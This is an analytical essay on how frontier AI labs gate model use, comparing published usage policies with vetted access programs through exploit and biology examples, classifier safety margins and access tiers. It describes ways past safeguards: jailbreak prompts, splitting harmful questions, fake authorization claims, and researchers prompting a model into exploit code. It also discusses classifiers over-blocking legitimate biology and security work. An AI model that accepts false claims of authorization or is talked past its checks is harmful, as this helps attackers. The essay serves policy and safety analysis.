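# Case-by-case authorization and fixed usage policies for frontier AI models

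## Two ways to decide who may do what with a model

Companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, limit what their customers may do with them. One way is a fixed usage policy, a set of published rules for all users, who need no individual approval. The other is use-by-use authorization, in which someone reviews a particular requester, purpose and setting and then gives or refuses permission. This permission, with its scope and conditions, is called a grant. Both ways require a closed model, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines as one that people can reach only through interfaces its developer controls. Once a developer has put a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) online for download, anyone can run it without asking for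 permission.

### The same request from a tester and a thief

After a flaw in widely used web software becomes public, someone might ask a model to write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems and report weaknesses, needs the exploit to check that last week's repair works, but a thief may use exactly the same words to request it for breaking into a server that hasn't been repaired.

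Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a *Usage Policy* that bans exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization and exempts security work that the owner has authorized. As written, the policy distinguishes the two people correctly. But a request may not contain any evidence of the owner's consent, so whoever enforces the policy has to believe everyone who claims consent, believe nobody, or guess from the wording. Safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block risky-looking requests and outputs, do much of the enforcement, and a classifier that has only the text can do no better than guess. In practice, the policy can easily end up being applied based on whether a request involves exploits rather than whether the owner authorized the work.

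An individual review goes after the missing facts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, printed a side-by-side comparison in May 2026. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user of the ordinary GPT-5.5 who asks for an exploit of a published flaw gets either a notice that the system has flagged the chat or a refusal with an offer of defensive help, such as a scanner for affected software versions. A user whom OpenAI has vetted as a defender gets the exploit, plus a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If that same user then asks to run the attack against a live server, the answer is no again; OpenAI kept that for a more permissive model and a smaller group. Before it widens access, OpenAI wants to be surer of the user's identity, of the systems on the receiving end and of the permission behind the work. (OpenAI picked these examples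 itself, so they illustrate the design. They are no evidence of how often the vetting gets people right.)

OpenAI kept the split for its next big model, Astra. It was the first model that the company placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the broadly released version helps with code review and patching but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, while a small group of testers got stronger cyber access first.

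### Dual-use requests and the two errors

The exploit is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The category is much wider than break-in tools. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July or from someone building a bomb. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* points out the same problem with a request to find the vulnerabilities in "my code", since the code may not be the requester's.

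With requests like these, any permission system will wrongly refuse some legitimate uses and wrongly approve some harmful ones. Making a filter stricter without giving it more information reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that systems working from content alone cannot avoid this tradeoff, because whether such a request is harmful depends on who made it and why. Some systems try to infer this context from the conversation, but users can make things up. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful question into several that each seem harmless.

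Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and allowing them for people who have verified something outside the chat, such as an identity document for moderately risky material or a biosafety certification for the riskiest biology. For requests that a lab would have refused anyway, this seems to give honest users another option without taking anything away. But I doubt labs would keep refusing only the same requests. A lab that can point blocked users to an application form may find it easier to block more of them, including some whose requests it would previously have answered.

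Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would add friction to 0.85% of all queries, though it could affect most of a virologist's queries.

### Rules, standards and timing

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the answer in advance (no driving above 50), from a standard, which leaves it to judgment in each case (drive with due care). Fixed policies and individual review can each use both. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Everyone can read that in advance, but someone still has to judge what counts as abusive. Individual review can also include numerical limits. In one access tier (a preset level of permission) of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an approved organization may have up to 75 users.

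Economists of law choose between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment by comparing the cost of writing a rule in advance with the cost of deciding cases later. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, takes a different approach. It says clear rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The exploit request arguably meets all three conditions, but under a flat rule against it, the penetration tester would never get help.

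A separate choice is whether to decide before use or let people start and penalize violations afterwards. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, suspension and termination of access among its responses to suspected violations. OpenAI has tried both approaches. The change history in its *Usage policies* records detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a process called "App Review" a year later. In October 2022, developers still had to submit an application but no longer had to wait for approval. In November, OpenAI dropped registration and turned to monitoring for violations. It has since brought back approval before use for some purposes, including national security work and services that resell direct access to its models.

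Penalties after misuse suit reversible harms and users who would mind losing their accounts. Neither applies to the thief, and suspending an account does not delete an exploit that the user has already copied elsewhere.

### What exactly the lab decides on

In case-by-case authorization, a case can be as small as a single output. OpenAI moved its training in this direction with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the change as a shift from judging the intent behind the input to judging the safety of the output. During training, a response that breaks the safety policy loses reward in proportion to the severity of the violation, and a safe response earns reward for being helpful, which can include declining and offering a safer alternative. When asked a detailed question about firing circuits for fireworks, the older model o3 supplied the numbers, whereas GPT-5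 withheld them and offered a checklist of what to ask the manufacturer. OpenAI found that the new training made mistakes less severe. However, a licensed pyrotechnician still can't get the numbers, because the output is equally dangerous whoever reads it.

A model that weighs each conversation on its merits is still mostly applying a general policy rather than authorizing each use separately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Claude typically cannot verify who is writing, so whatever it does for one sender it does for everyone who sends those words in that context.

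Some algebra (not Anthropic's) shows what follows. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, b the benefit to each honest sender, and h the harm from each misuse. Answering everyone beats refusing everyone when

(1 − p) × b > p × h.

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, the harm from a misuse can be up to 999 times the benefit to an honest user before refusal becomes the better policy. Now suppose that a review admits a group in which only one in 100,000 is malicious. The tolerable harm rises about a hundredfold, with no change in the model or the question. This is the whole case for reviewing people, in one line, and it also exposes the weak point: everything hangs on whether the review really lowers p, and a determined thief is exactly the person with a reason to get through it. (The sum also leaves out the cost of the review, and the chance that a refused thief gets the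 exploit elsewhere.)

Labs can also authorize something larger than a single output. Under the exceptions in its *Usage policies*, OpenAI may approve an otherwise prohibited use, but the approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. Anthropic requires an approved security firm that wants to serve its own customers to apply separately for each service or product. More often, a lab authorizes the requester. Once it has vetted a security team, nobody at the lab approves the team's exploits one at a time, so much of what is called use-by-use authorization is a decision about a person or an organization, followed by monitoring.

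The broadest decisions cover a whole class of requesters. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, whatever their record. In its October 2026 wording, the program also takes a more cautious approach to organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass capabilities on or repurpose them. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and need unusually deep access to do it, are another class. A decision at this level is quick to apply and treats members of the class alike. It is also hard for those members to distinguish from a fixed policy.

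Most real systems mix the two approaches. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gives a simple example. Anthropic blocked activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware, and users could not apply through the program to have that block adjusted. It also blocked exploitation of vulnerabilities by default, but defenders could apply to have that block adjusted. In mixed systems, the fixed policy sets the outer limits and covers most ordinary requests, while case-by-case review settles the disputed cases in between.

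### Four tests, and three older institutions

Four tests help in comparing the approaches:

- Consistency: do two penetration testers with the same credentials and the same job get the same answer?
- Precedent: does an earlier decision count as a reason to decide a similar case the same way, and can later requesters find out about it?
- Gaming: how easily can the thief get a yes by lying, or by reshaping the request until it fits?
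- Volume and delay: how many requests can the system handle, and how long does the tester wait while the flaw stays open?

The labs' programs are too new to have much of a record on any of these. Older institutions have decided cases for decades, and three are similar enough to be useful comparisons.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Its members read the research plan, weigh the risks against the benefits, and approve it, require changes or turn it down. Like a lab's reviewers, they apply broad standards to a stated purpose. Many separate boards review similar proposals, so one can check whether they agree. The comparison is weaker on whom the review protects. A board protects participants whom the researchers can inform and ask for consent, while the victims of a misused exploit take no part in the transaction.

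Export licensing offices decide whether a company may send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The exporter names the item, the recipient and the intended use, and the office can grant a license, attach conditions or refuse. Export licensing is the closest match in subject matter, since many of the goods are dual-use and the standing concern is diversion, in which an approved good or capability passes to an unapproved user or use. But a licensing office can see little of how a machine tool is used after export, whereas a lab can monitor use after approval. Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain their data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access. A lab should therefore be able to approve riskier requests than a licensing office could, at least where misuse would be visible in the logs. If a customer copies code out and runs it elsewhere,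 the lab can see little of how it is used, much as with an exported machine tool.

Large social media platforms use software and moderators to apply written rules to an enormous number of posts. They send some hard or prominent cases to reviewers with more time, context or authority, a step known as escalation. Much like a lab, a platform is a private company that combines a fixed policy with individual judgment. But outsiders can read public posts and argue that the platform treated two similar ones differently, whereas the requests a lab receives and the permissions it grants are mostly private. A platform can also limit the damage from a mistake somewhat by taking the post down.

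Unlike a licensing office, a lab earns money from the customers it approves, and those it refuses may go to a competitor or to an open model. It also doesn't owe applicants the procedures that a public agency would. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented and ad hoc, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The contrast with a public agency is limited, though, because the government can also intervene in a lab's access decisions. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, and according to RUSI, the company ended up suspending access for every customer.

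A lab may also replace a model within months of granting access to it. By contrast, a review board can assess a blood draw much as it did ten years ago, and an export license names an item with a specification. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to a model in a higher category of cyber risk, and in October Anthropic replaced its program's single level of access with three. A sound reason for approving the penetration tester in spring may therefore be a poor one by autumn, even if nothing about the tester has changed.

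## How a fixed usage policy is written and enforced

Most people who use a frontier model never apply for special permission, so only the fixed policy applies to them. The company publishes this policy as a list of prohibitions. It trains the model to decline much of what the list prohibits and runs safeguard classifiers alongside the model to catch what the training misses. It also checks account activity for patterns of misuse. If it suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow, suspend or close the account. Each step relies on different information, and the rule enforced on a user can differ considerably from the published one.

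### The published text

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude only through another company's app. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, and it has three parts.

The Universal Usage Standards apply to all users and all purposes, and they group their prohibitions under 15 headings. Some entries, such as the bans on designing biological weapons and on sexualizing children, have no exceptions, but others do. The heading on computer systems, for example, bans eight activities but exempts authorized security work, including work on systems the user owns and work for bug bounty programs, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

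The High-risk Use Case Requirements allow people to use Claude to make recommendations in 11 areas, for example to diagnose a patient or rank job applicants, but attach conditions. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI helped produce it. Separate conditions cover hardware that acts on the model's output without human approval, such as a mobile robot or a device that adjusts a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and any limits on speed, force or dose must be built into equipment that doesn't depend on the model.

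The exclusions from these requirements are fine-grained. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review. If it pays only part of the claim, a human must review the decision, because Anthropic doesn't count a reduced amount as "wholly favorable" to the customer.

The third part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, is a short list of duties for particular products. A company with a public-facing chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Products for minors have further rules. Anyone who deploys an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, is responsible for what the agent does.

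The policy that OpenAI put into force on November 20, 2026, is much shorter than Anthropic's. It groups its prohibitions under broad aims such as protecting people and respecting privacy, then adds a long passage on using OpenAI's models to train competing ones. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes that passage as a clarification of existing restrictions. Anthropic makes human review a condition of a permitted use, while OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The practical result is similar, but Anthropic defines who is qualified to do the review and what they must be able to change, and OpenAI defines neither. OpenAI's policy covers hacking in part of a single line, while Anthropic's has eight entries and an exemption on the subject.

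Usage policies differ in what they prohibit. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic prohibits deceiving voters and disrupting elections, but no longer has a blanket ban on political content. Neowin reported that Anthropic dropped that ban in 2025 after users complained that it was too broad and hindered legitimate research and writing. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content for everyone, while OpenAI's policy has no general ban on it for adults.

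Before the 2025 revision, Anthropic's rules on law enforcement had accumulated exceptions for back-office and analytical tools, and Anthropic found that these sometimes made it hard to tell what it permitted. The revision simplified the wording without changing what was allowed. The 2026 text is more detailed again, at least for high-risk uses. In 2025 the requirements for these uses covered only consumer-facing outputs, which was easy to state. They now also cover an employer's internal screening of applicants, and Anthropic needs a long list of exclusions to keep them from covering ordinary office work.

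Anthropic and OpenAI already had long lists of restrictions by industry standards in 2024. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) coded the policies of 30 developers line by line and identified 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them and OpenAI's 46, while the shortest, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. All 30 also prohibited generating content that breaks the law, so a policy with a short list is not necessarily permissive.

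### Facts inside the prohibitions

These texts look categorical, but many entries depend on facts about the particular case:

- Anthropic bans exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", the fact that was missing from the exploit request.
- Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, which depends on what the tracked person agreed to.
- Anthropic bans compiling files on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". A journalist and a stalker might compile the same file.
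- OpenAI bans tools that give others advice requiring a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That involvement happens in the customer's office, after the model has produced its answer.

A fixed policy can contain a lot of case-by-case judgment, but usually nobody independently checks the facts. A classifier reading a conversation can recognize a request for ransomware reasonably well, because the request itself violates the rule. It has much less evidence when a rule depends on consent, since a forged letter pasted into the chat may look as good as a real one.

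When Claude drafts legal advice, which is a high-risk use, Anthropic can see the draft but not whether a lawyer read it before the client did. In such cases the policy works mainly as a contract term. Klyman expects these terms to influence companies much more than individual users, because companies worry about legal risk. Klyman also argues that developers use these policies to shift responsibility onto users, some of whom are poorly able to take it on. A ban on self-harm content makes sense when applied to someone who spreads it maliciously, but less sense when applied to a person in danger who turns to a chatbot for help.

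### From training to suspension

A usage policy governs what users do, so the company needs another way to shape what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes later stages of training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic then tested how the model handled requests in areas that the usage policy covers. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. The public gets Fable, with stricter safeguards, and vetted users get Mythos.)

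The results were mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. This weakness is especially useful to the thief who wants an exploit, because the policy's exemption depends on authorization. The weakness also helps explain why Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone.

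The next layer is the classifiers, which work in two stages for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the system on examples of harmful exchanges, versions of them that imitate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers those the route to widespread abuse.

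Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin reduces how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that moves the boundary slightly may unlock only requests inside the margin.

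When the classifiers block a request to Fable, the user usually gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model, so a mistaken block does less harm than an outright refusal would. The weaker model may be good enough for everyday work, but someone who chose Fable because the problem was too hard for other models loses most of the benefit.

Classifiers examine traffic as it happens, and Anthropic also analyzes patterns of misuse afterwards. It introduced a 30-day data retention period with Fable 5, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* links to catching new kinds of attack and abuse spread over many requests. The stored data also helps Anthropic block fewer legitimate requests by mistake, which gives users some benefit in return for the privacy they give up. For businesses that don't want Anthropic to hold their data at all, the company announced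 a system in September 2026 that stores it in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

The last step is a penalty. Anthropic reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, so it doesn't have to prove one first. But it also states that being blocked is not by itself a sign of a violation. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in 4%, and that one session in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 sessions, 400 would trigger the safeguards, and at most one of those would be malicious. If a company suspended every blocked user, at least 399 of the 400 sessions it acted on would be innocent. It needs further evidence, such as repeated attempts to get around the block.

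Outsiders have had little chance to check how well companies enforce their policies. Klyman's enforcement counts come from transparency reports by 14 developers, fewer than the 30 whose policies the study coded. Ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave a justification when they enforced the rules. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. These figures are from 2024 and cover only disclosure, so a developer that didn't disclose this information may still have explained its decisions to the users affected. OpenAI now states in its policy that users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its policy to give reasons for a suspension.

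### Fable 5's biology block

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, on June 9, 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that its tests showed the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Its classifier could not yet separate that help from ordinary biology with enough confidence. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months, including for the many users who had no interest in biology.

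Separating harmful biology requests from legitimate ones is hard because legitimate biology often involves dangerous materials. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. According to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers know this and can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

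In a small outside test, seconds0, a little-known author, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5, using the first 15 from each subject. The classifier blocked 43, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance. The gap between biology and econometrics is too large for that, so the average of under 5% of sessions was a poor guide for a biology student.

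On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower block. The classifier has written rules, called a constitution, that describe what it should block and what it should allow. Anthropic revised those rules to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

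In Anthropic's testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users should now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians should get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure means that the new classifier stops about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the old one stopped, assuming the mix of requests stays the same. If the new classifier still catches everything harmful or dual-use, Anthropic had no lasting reason to stop at least 85 of those 100 requests. That condition is uncertain, because Anthropic wrote only that the classifier "generally" still triggers and gave no figure for harmful requests that now get through.

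Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the classifier's rules place the blocked content out of scope. A vaccine researcher's virology question is in scope, so blocking it counts as a success, even though it wrongly refuses a legitimate use. A fall in false positives therefore shows that the classifier is following its rules more closely, but the researcher's question may still be blocked.

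### Cyber blocks, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should do with four categories of cybersecurity use shows the gap between the published policy and the enforced one. The classifiers should block all "prohibited use", such as ransomware and other malware, and should also block "high-risk dual use", such as exploit development and penetration testing. "Low-risk dual use", such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, often gets through, though the safety margin catches a large fraction of it. The classifiers are not meant to stop "benign use", such as debugging and installing security updates.

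Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk category includes the daily work of security professionals, but it blocks the whole category for Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are trustworthy. This blocks authorized penetration testers even though they comply with the usage policy.

Anthropic tightened its cyber block before later loosening it. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Their report led to the US government order that made Anthropic suspend the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic considered the behavior routine defensive work but still trained a new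 classifier to block the technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

This episode suggests why fixed blocks might become stricter over time. One wrongful approval led to a government order and two and a half weeks without the model, while the extra wrongful refusals made individual programmers lose a little time. Market pressure pushes the other way but builds more slowly. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said the blocks were part of why its users wanted to depend less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

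Anthropic loosened the block on September 1 with Fable 5.1. All users can now look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which customers often receive software. The *System Card* argues that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

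In effect, Anthropic has replaced the owner's authorization, which the classifier can't check, with a fact that it can detect in the conversation. This is a clever way to write an enforceable rule, but either fact can be true without the other. Anyone, including a thief, can download the source code of open-source software. A hospital that wants to check a product it bought may have only the binary, and Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to search one.

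Reports of the improvement vary in what they count. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. ITPro described the 60% as a reduction in false positives. These are different quantities. Some of the drop in interventions presumably comes from allowing source-code searches, which changes the rule, and some from applying the rule more accurately. (Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That is probably the August improvement again, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.)

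Anthropic's own tests suggest that the change reduced the blocking of defensive work. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to the wider safety margin it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable. On a separate set of harmful examples, the classifiers got the highest possible score, so Anthropic found no sign that the looser rules had let more of these through. But the language model that picked out the defensive sessions, like the classifier, worked only from the traffic and couldn't check with the system's owner.

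### What users get, and where rewriting stops helping

A published policy gives users notice. OpenAI announced its latest changes on October 21 and put them into force 30 days later, which gave customers time to adjust. Users get much less notice of what the classifiers will block. Anthropic changed what Fable's safeguards block three times between June 9 and September 1, and a developer could not have predicted any of the changes from the usage policy. Anthropic did explain each change publicly, and its lists of blocked cyber activities are far more specific than the policy. It also warns that the classifiers may change in response to feedback or experience.

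Users also get a kind of equal treatment, because a hobbyist faces the same published rules as a bank, and nobody has to belong to a well-known institution to ask Fable about a lab result. But the same rule can still burden some users much more than others. At launch, the biology block made the model close to useless for a biology teacher without hindering an economist at all.

The clearest advantage of a fixed policy is speed. Users who stay within the rules don't have to apply for access or wait for a reviewer, and even a user whose request is blocked usually gets an answer from a weaker model right away.

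A fixed policy provides no way to recognize unusual cases. Klyman describes these policies as blanket bans because they don't let users generate prohibited content even when it would do more good than harm in a particular case. Klyman gives the example of Meta's policy for Llama 2, which prohibited some uses related to operating heavy machinery. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have violated the policy. In another of Klyman's examples, drug-related bans aimed at dealers can also stop social services from giving safety advice to people who use drugs.

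Better drafting can fix some of this. Anthropic now prohibits "illegally" producing or selling controlled substances, which leaves room for safety advice. The biology update worked in much the same way. A question about a blood test looks different from a request to modify a virus, so more detailed rules and better training data could separate them. Most of the blocked requests turned out to be distinguishable in this way.

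However detailed its constitution, a classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one, or a penetration tester from a thief. In both fields, Anthropic keeps the block for the public and lets professionals apply for access.

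## How labs approve individual requesters and uses

A penetration tester whose work Claude keeps blocking can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the cyber safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Suppose the tester works for a small firm that tests other companies' systems. The firm wants help writing exploits, so it applies for the middle of the program's three tiers, Red Team Access. (A red team is a group that attacks an organization with its consent, to see what a real attacker could do.)

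### One firm's application

An administrator applies for the whole firm, from the Claude account where staff will use the access, because approval doesn't carry over to the firm's other accounts. Under the process Anthropic describes in December 2026, the administrator shows a physical government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm then describes its security work and how it will use Claude. It also attests to its security controls, including background checks on staff. These controls matter because an attacker who can't get approved might try to break into an approved account.

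A testing firm must then show that it holds one of four credentials in its own name. It can be one of the bodies that assign numbers in the CVE list, the public catalog of known software flaws, or have recent credit there for finding a flaw. It can also be a full member of FIRST, an association of incident response teams, or hold a recognized testing accreditation.

A smaller firm with none of these can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, publicly offers testing services, and has at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a client reference or a redacted document from a job in the past 12 months. Meeting all these requirements does not guarantee approval.

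Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Reviewers therefore have much better evidence than a classifier does, because a year-old company with certified staff is harder to fake than a letter pasted into a chat.

However, none of this evidence shows that a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Its published evidence list doesn't include this confirmation for testing firms, though the usage policy still requires them to have the owner's consent. And a confirmation in an application is only a promise about future tests. Anthropic therefore relies on facts about the requester that make consent more likely. If the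 review works, it lowers the share of users who would misuse the answers, but Anthropic doesn't check the owner's consent for each exploit.

A firm that already qualifies for the lowest tier gets it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. In December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target.

### What each tier allows

The table shows the three tiers as Anthropic set them out in December. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires more than a password at login. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a physical security key, protects the account even if an employee lands on a fake login page.

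| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Cap on users | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations; an individual's access covers only that person | MFA; API keys replaced at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026: phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived API keys |
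| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations only | 75 | Phishing-resistant MFA; new API keys at least once a week; accounts on the company's own domain; devices that the organization controls; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and flight operating systems; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only | 25 | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

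(The conditions on API keys are stricter in practice than the application suggests. Organizations that use the upper tiers through Anthropic's developer console have to turn the keys off altogether.)

Some activities stay prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline, typically by flooding it with traffic
- damage in the physical world
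- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last item will mostly catch people who state their intent. The list isn't exhaustive, and the usage policy also applies in full.

The tiers leave room for judgment. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", while exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. A tester who wants an exploit only to check that a repair works could plausibly fall under either. Only Specialized Access requires applicants to show that the tier below is insufficient, by listing activities they can't accomplish with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for this tier, since most grid security work is defensive.

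Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company started Project Glasswing in April to give Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software, so they would have time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. When Anthropic introduced the tiers in October, it moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring them to be approved again for current models. New applicants for that tier go through an in-depth review in which the US government takes part.

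Mythos models became much easier to get. By December, every tier included Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, even the tier that accepts individual bug hunters, although the safeguards vary by tier. Between April and December, the main question shifted from who could use the model at all to what each approved user could do with it.

### Named users, monitoring and withdrawal

If the firm gets Red Team Access, on most products its administrator must assign the access to particular staff before they can use it. In the developer console, the administrator adds them to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings, and turns the access on there. Only people on the team named in the application are eligible, and every administrator of the organization counts toward the limit of 75 people. If the firm exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number is back to 75 or fewer.

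The cheaper Team plan, which offers only Defense Access, has much looser control. Approval applies to every user in the organization, and the administrator can't restrict it to the people who do security work.

Anthropic monitors approved users through the data it retains, and by default, people review the program's automated safety flags. Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without data retention.

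The permission has no published end date, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The power to narrow seems useful because it allows a milder response than closing an account. A firm that once goes beyond what its tier allows could lose permission for exploit development but keep it for malware analysis.

### Approval for a class of uses

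The program mostly authorizes a requester for a class of uses, so nobody at Anthropic reviews the firm's exploits one by one.

An approval email from the older, single-level version of the program shows how wide that class can be. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent to an applicant at Fintable on September 2, says the company has adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described" and may revoke or narrow the adjustment if activity falls outside them. But it also says that dual-use work in general, such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty work, will no longer be blocked by default. The software therefore seems to allow more than the applicant has permission to do, leaving monitoring to catch uses outside that permission.

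According to the email, command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have already broken into, also stays blocked whatever the applicant's status. It isn't on the December list of prohibited activities. Red teams use such infrastructure to imitate attackers, so Anthropic may now allow some of it in the upper tiers, but the program page is unclear on this point.

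By default, the program covers only internal use, meaning security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that serves customers needs a second approval, for external use. The small testing firm's main business is testing other companies' systems, so it needs this approval in addition to Red Team Access.

Anthropic sorts external uses by how close the customer gets to the model:

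- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review everything the customer receives. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The small testing firm would apply under this heading.
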